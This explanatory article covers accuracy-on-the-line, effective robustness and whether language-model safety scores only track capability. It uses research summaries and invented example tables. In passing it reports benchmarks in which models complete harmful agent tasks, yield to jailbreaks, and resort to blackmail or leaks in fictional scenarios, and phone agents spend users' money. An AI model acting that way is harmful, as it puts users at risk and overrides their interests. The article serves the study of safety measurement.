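# Accuracy-on-the-line, effective robustness and capability-adjusted measures of language-model safety

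## Why a better safety score may only reflect a more capable model

Effective robustness measures how much more accurate an image classifier is on unfamiliar photographs than its accuracy on familiar ones would predict. Some researchers now want a similar correction for the safety scores of language models. Newer language models tend to be better than older ones at most tasks, and many safety scores rise along with their other scores. You therefore can't tell from a higher safety score alone whether the developer worked on safety or just built a more capable model.

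Safety scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the standard recipe, in which developers may do anything they like with the training set and then compete for rank on a held-back test set. Capability benchmarks measure how well a model performs a task, while safety benchmarks measure its potential to cause harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, gives an example in which the more capable model may be less safe. GPT-5 is more coherent and knows more than its much older predecessor GPT-2, but it may count as worse on safety because it can produce a weapon design and GPT-2 cannot.

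### One benchmark, collected twice

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a classifier's accuracy on it is the share of test photographs it labels correctly. Researchers had competed on the same test photographs for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected 10,000 new photographs, also from the photo-sharing site Flickr and uploaded in a similar period, and hired workers on the same online marketplace to check the labels under the original instructions. On this new test set, now known as ImageNetV2, accuracy was roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower, and the best model fell from 83% to 72%.

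Bad luck cannot account for a drop of that size, since with 10,000 photographs chance moves an accuracy by about one point either way. Another suspect was over-tuning: developers might have adjusted their models, year after year, until they suited the particular photographs in the old test set. But then the newest models should have lost the most, and they lost slightly less than the older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder for the models, despite all the care taken to match them. People hardly notice the difference. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, five people labelled images from both sets; four of them lost less than one point on the new photographs and the fifth gained half a point, while a classifier called FixRes lost 5.9. (The two studies count correct answers differently, so the 5.9 is comparable with the human figures and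 not with the 11 to 14.)

In statistics, a sample's distribution is the population it comes from. A distribution shift is a change in that population between training and testing. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on the same task with test data from a different source. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, accuracy on the original test set is ID and accuracy on ImageNetV2 is OOD. The shift to ImageNetV2 is very mild. Other OOD test sets contain everyday objects in a variety of scenes, or frames from videos.

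### How a third quantity upsets a comparison

Every score fell on ImageNetV2, but the order of the models barely changed, so models with high ID accuracy also had high OOD accuracy. This makes it hard to tell which model handles a shift best. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two hypothetical models. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model's OOD accuracy is one point higher, but its accuracy drops 14 points under the shift, while the first model's drops 5. Taori and colleagues would call the first model more robust.

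Standard accuracy is a confounder, a third quantity that affects both of the things being compared and so makes one look like the cause of the other. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size and reading skill rise together because older children have bigger feet and have spent more years at school. Among children of the same age, most of the link should disappear. Similarly, a training technique may raise OOD accuracy merely by raising accuracy everywhere. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that higher standard accuracy explained many apparent gains in robustness.

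Comparing only models of equal accuracy would solve the problem, but there are seldom enough of them, so researchers fit a line instead. They plot each model as a point, with the suspected confounder on the horizontal axis and the score of interest on the vertical axis, and draw the straight line that best fits the points, usually by minimising the sum of the squared vertical distances. The line gives an expected score for any value of the confounder. A model's residual is its actual score minus its expected score. Effective robustness is a residual of this kind, with OOD accuracy as the score of interest.

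The table below applies the procedure to five invented language models, with a general capability score in place of ID accuracy and a safety score in place of OOD accuracy. The best-fitting line is expected safety = 10 + 0.8 × capability.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Expected safety | Residual | Rank by safety | Rank by residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 47 | 42 | +5 | 4 | 1 |
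| B | 50 | 40 | 50 | −10 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 60 | 61 | 58 | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 66 | +4 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 80 | 72 | 74 | −2 | 1 | 4 |

Model E has the best safety score but drops to fourth place after the subtraction, because a model that capable would be expected to score 74. Model A rises from fourth to first. Someone choosing between the two for a job would still have reason to prefer E, since A's higher rank doesn't make it safer to use. The residual measures only whether a model is safer than expected for its capability.

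A model's residual also depends on the reference set, the models used to fit the line. With only five models in the set, each one has a large effect on the line. Removing B makes the refitted line flatter and higher at the low end, so A's residual falls from +5 to about −0.7 even though A itself hasn't changed.

### Measuring how closely two scores move together

Whether this kind of subtraction is worth doing depends on how strongly the two scores are related. A correlation coefficient measures this on a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means that the scores rise together in perfect step, 0 means that they have no such relation, and −1 means that one falls as the other rises. Pearson's correlation, the common version, assumes a straight-line relation. Rank correlation (usually Spearman's) avoids this assumption by replacing each score with its rank. In the table, the capability and safety rankings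 are the same except that A and B swap places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9.

R² is the share of the variation in one score that the fitted line accounts for, here 0.81. For a straight line through two variables, it equals the square of Pearson's coefficient, so a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to only 49% of the variation, as Miot (2018) notes in *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies*. Even a safety benchmark with a fairly high capability correlation may therefore leave half of the variation between models unexplained. Some of that half could be real differences in safety, and some will be noise. Miot also advises looking at the scatter plot before computing any coefficient, and not extending a correlation to a range or population outside the sample. Both cautions apply well to AI models.

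Partial correlation measures whether two quantities are still correlated after the influence of a third is removed from both. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, used it to compare safety tests for agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools. They ranked the models on two tests and on a capability score built from two knowledge exams. They then fitted a line predicting each set of test ranks from the capability ranks and correlated the two sets of residuals.

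One of the tests was AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The other used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. The partial correlation between them was 0.72 across 19 models, so models that complied less on one test tended to comply less on the other, beyond what their exam results would predict. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few models. When Wang and colleagues resampled the companies that had made the models, they got a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Some agreement is also unsurprising because both tests score compliance with harmful requests.

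### Carrying the subtraction over to safety

Three kinds of safety metric are common for language models. Truthfulness metrics measure how often a model gives a true answer, for instance on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions. Calibration metrics measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Refusal metrics measure how often a model declines harmful requests and, in tests such as XSTest, how often it wrongly declines harmless requests that look harmful.

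Greater capability could raise safety scores, since a model that knows more will fall for fewer common misconceptions. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. They noted that better accuracy is simply better capability, so researchers who want a clear gain in safety should work on the other two. They illustrated the general problem with anomaly detection, the skill of flagging inputs unlike the training data, which is a recognised safety goal. Their plot of anomaly detection against ImageNet accuracy showed that ordinary image classifiers got better at it as they got more accurate, with no safety work involved. They held that safety research should improve safety by more than would have happened by default, and a trend line is one way to estimate that default improvement.

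In *Safetywashing*, Scholl (2022) proposed the term, by analogy with greenwashing, for presenting work as more helpful to AI safety than it is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in a paper also titled *Safetywashing*, applied it to capability gains presented as safety advances, and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise and fall with general capability.

One can object that a safety gain is valuable whatever its source. That seems right for a hospital that needs truthful answers, whether they come from honesty training or from a bigger model. It is less convincing for someone deciding which safety research to fund, since companies already have a commercial reason to fund capability. Greater capability also carries risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika observed that a more intelligent model can avoid more failures but can also do more damage, either through its own actions or when someone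 malicious uses it.

Researchers who study image models subtract the part of a robustness gain that ordinary accuracy predicts. Can the same method separate improvements in a language model's safety from improvements in its general capability?

Some safety scores may need little adjustment for capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which scores how prone models are to dangerous behaviour in fields such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general quality, which therefore accounts for about 1% of the variation in safety. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how models handle human rights in people's actual lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on average safety. The direction of the relationship can also differ between safety metrics. In the 2024–25 models that Wang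 and colleagues tested, capability had almost no correlation with resistance to jailbreaks (0.08) and a negative correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The negative correlation shrank to −0.16 when they added newer models, so it is weak evidence that more capable models behave worse, but it is still a reason not to assume that they behave better.

A lack of capability can also make a safety score too low or too high. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, gave small language models extra training on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. Some then replied to harmful requests with a single meaningless character, and an automatic judge marked many of those replies as unsafe. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, found that a lack of capability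 can make agents that operate a phone look safer. They tested eight agents on risky decisions, such as whether to tap a button that spends the user's money. The weakest, AutoGLM 9B, took the unsafe action in only 9.5% of cases, but it made the safe choice in only 19% and did nothing useful in the other 71.5%.

Miot's advice to look at the data points first matters in the same experiment, because a straight line through the following three agents would not predict the behaviour of any of them. AutoGLM scored 26.7 on ordinary phone tasks. GELab-Zero 4B scored 47.9, enough to find the right buttons, and took the unsafe action in 41.5% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the eight agents at 62.9, was back down at 10.4%.

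## How out-of-distribution accuracy follows in-distribution accuracy

For image classifiers, a straight line relating in-distribution accuracy to accuracy on new test photographs often predicts the latter to within a point or two. Such a line would work poorly for those phone agents. Researchers first noticed the line while checking models for over-tuning.

### The first re-collections

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, trucks and airplanes. A year before the ImageNet experiment, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, collected about 2,000 new test photographs for it. The originals came from a larger collection in which every picture has a keyword, and the researchers matched the keywords as well as the classes. The most common keyword among the CIFAR-10 airplanes is "stealth bomber", so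 matching the classes alone could have given a different mix of aircraft. One researcher picked candidates under the original instructions, a second removed the unclear ones, and nobody ran a classifier on the new photographs until the set was complete.

All 30 models lost accuracy. ResNets, a widely used type of neural network, fell from about 93% to 85%, and the best model fell from 97.1% to 93.0%. Yet no model moved more than four places in the ranking, and a simple formula described the results well: new accuracy = 1.62 × original accuracy − 65.5 points. There were small departures from the formula. For example, Cutout, a technique that blanks out part of each training picture, raised one network's original accuracy by 0.12 points and its accuracy on the new photographs by about 1.5 points, while the formula predicts a rise of 0.2. But each new accuracy is uncertain by about a point either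 way because there were only 2,000 new photographs.

Recht and colleagues looked for a fixable cause of the drop. Retuning one network's training settings recovered 0.6 points. Adding half of the new photographs to its training data recovered at most 0.5 points on the rest, so the new photographs did not seem to differ in a way that a network could quickly learn.

In 2019 the same team fitted one line to a larger group of CIFAR-10 models and another to the ImageNet models. The slopes were 1.69 and 1.11, so each point gained on the original test set brought more than a point on the new one. The ImageNet formula is new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points. For ResNet-152, which scored 78.3% on the original test set, it predicts 66.7% on the new one, and the model scored 67.0%.

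The position of the line depended on small choices in data collection. Recht and colleagues built three new ImageNet test sets from one pool of candidates, varying only how often workers had to agree that a photograph showed its class. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 percentage points lower on the new set that best matched it and 2.1 points higher on the set of photographs that workers picked most often. The models followed a straight line on all three sets.

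### The probit scale

On ordinary percentage axes, a straight line can't hold across the whole range. The 2019 formula for CIFAR-10 predicts that a model with 43% accuracy on the original test set will score zero on the new one, although random guessing among ten classes would get 10%. A one-point gain also removes a larger share of a model's mistakes when its accuracy is already high. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of mistakes, while going from 50% to 51% reduces it by only 2%.

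The probit transform stretches the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%. It replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point that has a share p of the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. The logit transform, log(p/(1 − p)), has a similar effect. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, compared the fits for 66 ImageNet models. Switching from percentage to probit axes raised R² from 0.988 to 0.998 and reduced the largest prediction error from 4.4 points to one point.

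Recht and colleagues offered a possible reason why the bell curve fits. Suppose that every photograph has a difficulty t and every model a skill s, and that the model labels the photograph correctly with probability Φ(s − t). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, a model's accuracy on that set is

Φ((s − m) / √(v + 1)).

The probit transform removes the Φ, so a model's probit accuracy on each test set is a linear function of s. The two probit accuracies are therefore linear functions of each other. Harder photographs in the new set lower the line, and a wider spread of difficulties flattens it. The team meant this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. Its central assumption is that skill, a single number, is the only property of a model that affects its accuracy on either set.

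### Three thousand models

These early lines came from re-collected test sets and, for the most part, from one family of neural networks. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked how far the pattern extends. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Train many different models on data from one distribution.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-back data from that distribution (ID) and on data from another (OOD).
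3. Plot each model as a point on probit axes and see how close the points lie to a line.

"Accuracy on the Line" reports training more than 3,000 models and running about 100,000 evaluations. The models included modern neural networks and much older methods, such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture according to the most similar training pictures. The older and newer methods fell on the same lines relating out-of-distribution accuracy to in-distribution accuracy.

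| Training data | What changes in the OOD test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | First re-collection (CIFAR-10.1) | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Second re-collection, other annotators (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs from ImageNet (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | Re-collection (ImageNetV2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst-scoring world region | 162 | 0.984 |
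| Computer-drawn objects | New background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pre-trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite result is the most useful for practice because its shift comes from the passage of time and from geography. The wildlife results scatter much more widely around the line. Many species have ten or fewer photographs in the test set, so part of that scatter is measurement error. Miller and colleagues also found shifts with no clear line, including one between hospitals.

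An R² of 0.99 is partly a result of how widely the models' accuracies vary. When accuracies range from little better than guessing to 95% or more, even a rough trend explains most of the variation. The same trend would explain less among a few models of similar accuracy. Miller and colleagues therefore also stated their claim in terms of prediction error, conjecturing that, for shifts such as the one to ImageNetV2, a probit line predicts OOD accuracy to within one percentage point for any model trained in the standard way on ID data alone.

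### What moves a model along the line

Miller and colleagues tested whether some ways of making a classifier more accurate help more than others under a distribution shift. They used three kinds of CIFAR-10 model: weak, middling and strong. They varied the strong network's depth from 18 to 101 layers and its learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the network) from 0.00001 to 10. They tested it after each of 350 passes through the training data. They also retrained the models on random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 training photographs.

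All of these changes moved the models far along the line but hardly away from it. With the second re-collection as the OOD test, R² stayed at 0.99 in each of the three experiments. A half-trained network had about the same OOD accuracy as a fully trained but weaker model with the same ID accuracy. On satellite images, average accuracy followed the same pattern, and accuracy in the worst region followed it slightly less closely.

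A model trained for another kind of robustness can still fall on the line. Recht and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand deliberately crafted changes to the pixels. Its accuracy on the new test set was almost exactly what its accuracy on the original test set predicted.

Size has a similar effect in newer models. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on disturbances of gradually increasing strength, found that larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones. But in the DeiT3 family, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.358 after controlling for ID accuracy. Larger DeiT3 models did better under the shift because they were more accurate in general, and at equal ID accuracy they did slightly worse.

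Someone who only wants high OOD accuracy can therefore often just choose the model with the highest ID accuracy.

### Why older theory allowed the line but did not predict it

Mathematicians had studied distribution shift long before these experiments. Their classical results have the form

|acc_D − acc_D′| ≤ d(D, D′),

where acc_D is a model's accuracy on the original distribution D, acc_D′ is its accuracy on the shifted distribution D′, and d is some measure of the distance between the two. One such measure is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.

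This inequality limits how far accuracy can move, but doesn't determine where a model ends up within those limits. Some ImageNet models lost about 14 points on ImageNetV2, so d must be at least 0.14 there. ResNet-152 has 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet, so the inequality allows anything from about 64% to 92% on ImageNetV2. The fitted line predicts 66.7%, which is 0.3 points from the measured accuracy. The inequality gives a narrow range only if d is tiny, in which case accuracy barely changes. In the experiments, accuracy changed a lot and was still easy to predict.

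### A Gaussian model of the shift

Miller and colleagues proved that a line must appear in a simple artificial setting. The setting has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each example x is a list of d numbers. (From here on, d is the number of dimensions, not a distance.) The examples of class +1 scatter around a centre μ and those of class −1 around −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies each of the d numbers by its own weight from a list θ, adds the products, and predicts the class from the sign of the total.

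The shift changes the centres and the scatter:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ.

Here α scales the distance between the classes and γ scales the scatter. Δ is a unit vector in a random direction, and β sets how far the centres move in that direction.

Accuracy on the original data is easy to calculate. Multiply the classifier's total by y, so that a positive number means a correct answer. The result follows a normal distribution with mean θ·μ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ, where θ·μ is the sum of products and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The probability that it is above zero is

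acc_D = Φ(θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ)).

The probit of accuracy is therefore a ratio of signal to noise. Repeating the calculation with μ′ and σ′ gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_D′) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(acc_D) + (β/(γσ)) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

The first term is the line. Its slope is α/γ because the shift multiplies the signal by α and the noise by γ, whichever classifier one picks. The second term is the deviation from the line, and it depends on how far Δ happens to point in the classifier's own direction. In high dimensions that is almost never far. The squares of Δ's d coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d, and the same is true along any direction that one fixes before drawing Δ. Theorem 1 in the paper makes this exact. With probability at least 1 − δ, the deviation is no larger than

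(β/(γσ)) × √(2 log(2/δ) / d).

If β/(γσ) = 0.5 and the probability is 95%, the limit with 100 dimensions is 0.14 on the probit scale, or three to four percentage points for a classifier near 82% accuracy. With 100,000 dimensions it is 0.004, or about a tenth of a point. A version of the theorem that covers 3,000 classifiers at once raises the latter limit only to 0.008.

The proof requires the classifier to be independent of Δ. Any classifier trained only on the original data meets this condition, since those data contain no information about the direction of the shift. The condition fails if an adversary picks the direction after seeing the classifier, and it may fail if the classifier is trained on extra data that resemble the shifted data.

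For example, if α = 0.7 and γ = 1, the classes move 30% closer together, the scatter stays the same, and the slope is 0.7. If we ignore the small deviation, three classifiers would score as follows.

| ID accuracy | Probit | Probit × 0.7 | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.59 | 72% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.90 | 82% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.15 | 88% |

Between the last two rows, ID accuracy rises by 5 points and OOD accuracy by 6. So if the models are accurate enough, a slope below 1 on probit axes can look like a slope above 1 on percentage axes. A real example is CIFAR-10, whose first re-collection gave a slope of 1.69 in percentages, while *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found a slope of 0.84 on probit axes.

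The theorem is only a partial explanation. It covers only linear classifiers on two-class problems, although nearest neighbours and random forests (which take a vote among many decision trees) followed the same line in simulations. The theorem's line also has no offset, so a classifier with 50% accuracy before the shift still has 50% after it. Baek and colleagues fitted lines to real data and found offsets of −0.22 for the CIFAR-10 re-collection and −0.31 for ImageNetV2. The difficulty model of Recht and colleagues does allow for an offset.

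### Models that get the same photographs right

Mania and Sra derived an approximate line from the similarity of the models, rather than from the shape of the data as in the Gaussian setting. They measured the dominance probability, which is the share of photographs that the weaker of two models classifies correctly and the stronger one gets wrong. If two classifiers with accuracies of 70% and 80% made their mistakes independently, it would be 14% (0.7 × 0.2). Across all pairs of their 66 ImageNet models, it was always below 9%, and it was below 5% for about three quarters of the pairs.

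Suppose a better model is right wherever a weaker one is, and on some further photographs too. If three such models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the second is right on an extra 10% of photographs, and the third on another 10%. If the shift changes the frequency of both groups of extra photographs by the same factor, OOD accuracy rises in two equal steps and the three points lie on a line.

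A shift could also affect the two groups differently. Mania and Sra give an example in which the three OOD accuracies are 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points above the line through the other two. They exclude such cases by limiting the size of the shift. For any three models, the frequency of each mixed pattern of right and wrong answers (such as the first model right and the other two wrong) may change only by a limited factor, plus a small allowance. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the patterns became at most 31% less common or 38% more common, with an allowance of less than one percentage point.

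Together, the two conditions keep the middle model within 5.5 points of the line, but neither is enough alone. Mania and Sra constructed a case with a shift of the same size but independent mistakes, and the middle model was 16.3 points off the line.

Mania and Sra's guarantee is loose. Across their full range of ImageNet models, from 21% to 83% accuracy, it allows misses of nearly 11 points even if the dominance probabilities are all zero, and the real models missed by much less. The guarantee is also hard to use as a forecast, because checking the size of the shift takes labelled data from both distributions. They leave open why different networks get the same photographs right.

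Their analysis weakens the case that the probit scale is fundamental. On percentage axes, two straight segments joined at the sixth-weakest model fitted the ImageNet results with an R² of 0.997, almost as well as the probit line did. The probit curve may be just one convenient way to describe a slightly curved trend. Their account also implies that a model could depart from the trend by correctly classifying photographs that stronger models get wrong.

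### Finding the line without labels

Fitting a trend line normally requires labelled OOD data, which can be expensive. Baek and colleagues found a way to do it for neural networks without OOD labels. They used agreement, the share of inputs to which two models give the same label, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers.

"Agreement-on-the-Line" plots the OOD agreement of pairs of models against their ID agreement, on probit axes. Wherever accuracy followed a tight line, agreement did too, and the two lines nearly coincided. For ImageNetV2, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.95 and the agreement line 0.97. For satellite images, both slopes were 0.95. On tumour images from different hospitals, neither accuracy (R² = 0.26) nor agreement (R² = 0.23) followed a clear line. If agreement doesn't follow a clear line, using it to estimate OOD accuracy is therefore unlikely to work.

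The simplest version of the method fits a line to the agreements and applies it to a model's ID accuracy. For a network with 95% ID accuracy, the agreement line predicts 88.6% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 re-collection, while a line fitted using the labels predicts 87.9%. A more elaborate version, ALine-D, also uses how often the model agrees with each of the others. Its average error was 1.1 points on that re-collection, 1.3 on satellite images and 2.1 on ImageNetV2, but 3.9 on the second CIFAR-10 re-collection and about 5 on the two sets without a tight line. Another method, based on the models' confidence, had a smaller error on ImageNetV2 (1.1 points) but an error of about 12 points on those two sets.

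The user doesn't need a large collection of models. Snapshots of a single network taken during training gave an average error of 2.2 points on the CIFAR-10 re-collection and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. A follow-up, *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), set out to adapt the method to foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adjust to particular tasks.

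It is not obvious why this works. Two models can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake, so agreement need not change under a shift in the way that accuracy does. For older methods such as random forests, agreement often follows a line, but a different one from accuracy. An earlier theory linked agreement to accuracy if the models' combined confidence is well calibrated. *ODP-Bench* (2025) checked that condition on two OOD image sets, and it failed on both. Plain agreement still ranked models by OOD accuracy very well, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98, and the higher correlation was on the set with the worse calibration.

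## Effective robustness: scoring a model by its distance from the line

Image classifiers with the same ID accuracy usually have similar OOD accuracy. Effective robustness identifies the exceptions by measuring how far a model is from the trend line relating the two. Taori and colleagues introduced the measure in 2020 and found that most techniques for making classifiers robust did not move them above the line. A year later, the model CLIP scored far above it, and researchers began to look for the reason.

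### Two measures of robustness

Write acc₁(f) for the accuracy of a model f on the standard test set and acc₂(f) for its accuracy on the shifted one. The trend line is a function β that turns the first accuracy into an expected value for the second. The effective robustness of f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

A model on the line scores zero. Taori and colleagues fitted β to only 78 of their 204 models. These standard models had learned from the usual ImageNet training photographs and nothing else, and their developers had not designed them for robustness. Including the other models would have pulled the line towards them and hidden part of any advantage they had. (With safety metrics it is harder to say which language models should count as standard.)

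The fit uses logit axes. To find β for a model with 80% accuracy, one converts 80% to a logit, reads the expected logit off the line, and converts that back to a percentage, so ρ is in percentage points. A vertical gap of 0.1 on the logit axis equals 2.5 points when accuracy is near 50%, but 0.9 points when it is near 90%.

The accuracy of Taori and colleagues' two hypothetical models fell from 80% to 75% and from 90% to 76%. If the trend line has a slope of 0.7 on probit axes and no offset, it predicts 72.2% for the first model and 81.5% for the second, so their effective robustness is about +3 and −5.5 points. On the percentage line that Recht and colleagues fitted to ImageNetV2, the same models would score +6.4 and −3.7. The first model is more robust on either line, but the size of a residual is hard to interpret without knowing which line was used.

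Relative robustness compares a model with its own untreated version. If f′ is the model f after some intervention, such as a new way of training, then

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

Taori and colleagues argue that a useful intervention needs both ρ and τ to be positive. The model may just have become more accurate everywhere if only τ is positive, and the intervention may have made it less accurate if only ρ is. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, raised a model's effective robustness just by mixing it with a classifier that guesses at random.

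Simple arithmetic reproduces the effect. A model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet and 68.8% on ImageNetV2 lies on the probit line that Baek and colleagues fitted. If it guesses at random on half of the photographs, its accuracies fall to about 40% and 34.4%. The line predicts 29.1% on ImageNetV2 for a model with 40% on ImageNet, so ρ rises from 0 to +5.3 points. But τ is −34.4 points, and the model is now worse on both datasets.

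### What the 204 models showed

Taori and colleagues tested their models in 213 conditions. Most of these used photographs that software had altered, for example with noise, blur or fog. Seven were natural shifts, with unaltered images. Four of the seven were dataset shifts: ImageNetV2, the everyday objects of ObjectNet, and two sets of video frames. Two were consistency shifts, which take a model's worst answer among neighbouring video frames that look almost the same to a person. (The seventh, ImageNet-A, does not follow a single straight line.)

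Most robustness techniques left a model on the line under the dataset shifts. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions were trained on far more data than ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs. But extra data did not always help, as these results on ImageNetV2 show.

| Model | Additional training data | ImageNet accuracy | ρ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Photographs of 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 | 76.2% | +2.1 |
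| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram images | 85.1% | +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million images collected by Google | 88.3% | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | 79.2% | −0.23 |
| BiT ResNet-101 (triple width) | ImageNet's full collection of about 21,800 classes | 84.8% | −1.35 |

A gain of one or two points in a single model is hard to tell from noise, because standard models also scatter around the line. A wide version of ResNet-101 scored −0.87, and SE-ResNeXt-101 scored +0.47. The Instagram result is more convincing because four networks of different sizes trained on those images all scored between +1.26 and +1.59. The practical benefit was still small. EfficientNet-L2 lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the 8.6 the line predicted.

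Taori and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of ImageNet, some with as little as one thirty-second of the images and others with as few as 125 of the classes. These networks were less accurate but stayed on the line. So if extra data helps, it is probably because the new images differ from the old ones.

Adversarial training, which prepares a network for pixel changes designed to fool it, looked much better on the consistency shifts. Adversarially trained models had an average ρ of +6.7 points on one of the two video sets. Calculating τ also requires the same network without adversarial training, which Taori and colleagues had for the models based on ResNet-50. Those models had an average ρ of +4.3 and an average τ of −8.5. Adversarial training had lowered their accuracy so much that an ordinary ResNet-50 did better even on the worst frames.

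Some interventions raised both ρ and τ on a particular shift. A ResNet-50 trained on heavily compressed images scored ρ = +5.4 and τ = +6.3 on frames from YouTube videos, but its ρ on ImageNetV2 was −0.21.

### Robustness to artificial damage

Many of the techniques had worked on synthetic shifts (altered photographs), and Taori and colleagues checked whether this robustness carries over to natural shifts. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. The correlation for image corruptions was higher, at 0.61, on frames from one video dataset.

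Training on photographs with altered colour saturation helped one network handle that change but almost no others. Altering the saturation of test photographs lowered its accuracy by 1 point, compared with 12 for an ordinary network. On neighbouring video frames, it lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19.

Gu and colleagues had earlier reported more hopeful results, with correlations near 0.95 between robustness to colour changes and robustness on video. Taori and colleagues found correlations between about 0.1 and 0.5. They suggest two reasons for the difference. The first is that more accurate models do better on both kinds of test, which can raise the correlation even if the two kinds of robustness are unrelated, and Gu and colleagues had not fully corrected for this. The second is that people had checked the video frames more strictly in the later study.

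### CLIP leaves the line

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with text. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, which are trained to give similar outputs for an image and its own caption, and different outputs for an image and another image's caption. To classify a photograph, the user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and CLIP picks the description that fits best. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the task.

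The best zero-shot CLIP model was about as accurate on ImageNet as a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, but far more accurate under natural shifts. Radford and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven natural test sets: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, two sets of video frames, a set of sketches, and ImageNet-R, which holds paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Zero-shot CLIP models narrowed the gap between ImageNet accuracy and this average by up to 75%. Fang and colleagues reported that CLIP lost 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet models lose about 12.

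Some of this advantage may come from the class names. One of the YouTube test sets has a class "person", which ImageNet lacks. An ImageNet model is marked correct if it predicts baseball player, bridegroom or scuba diver, while CLIP can predict "person" directly. When Radford and colleagues wrote class names to suit each test set, CLIP's average effective robustness rose by 5 points. Most of that gain came from a few sets whose classes match ImageNet's badly, so a residual on such a set partly measures how well the model's labels match the set's classes.

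CLIP may also have seen the test images during training. Radford and colleagues looked for duplicates in 35 test sets and found a median overlap of 2.2%, which rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. ObjectNet cannot overlap, because its photographs are newer than CLIP's training data. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) still suggests that overlap may explain part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts. It also reports that CLIP was not robust to synthetic shifts or adversarial attacks.

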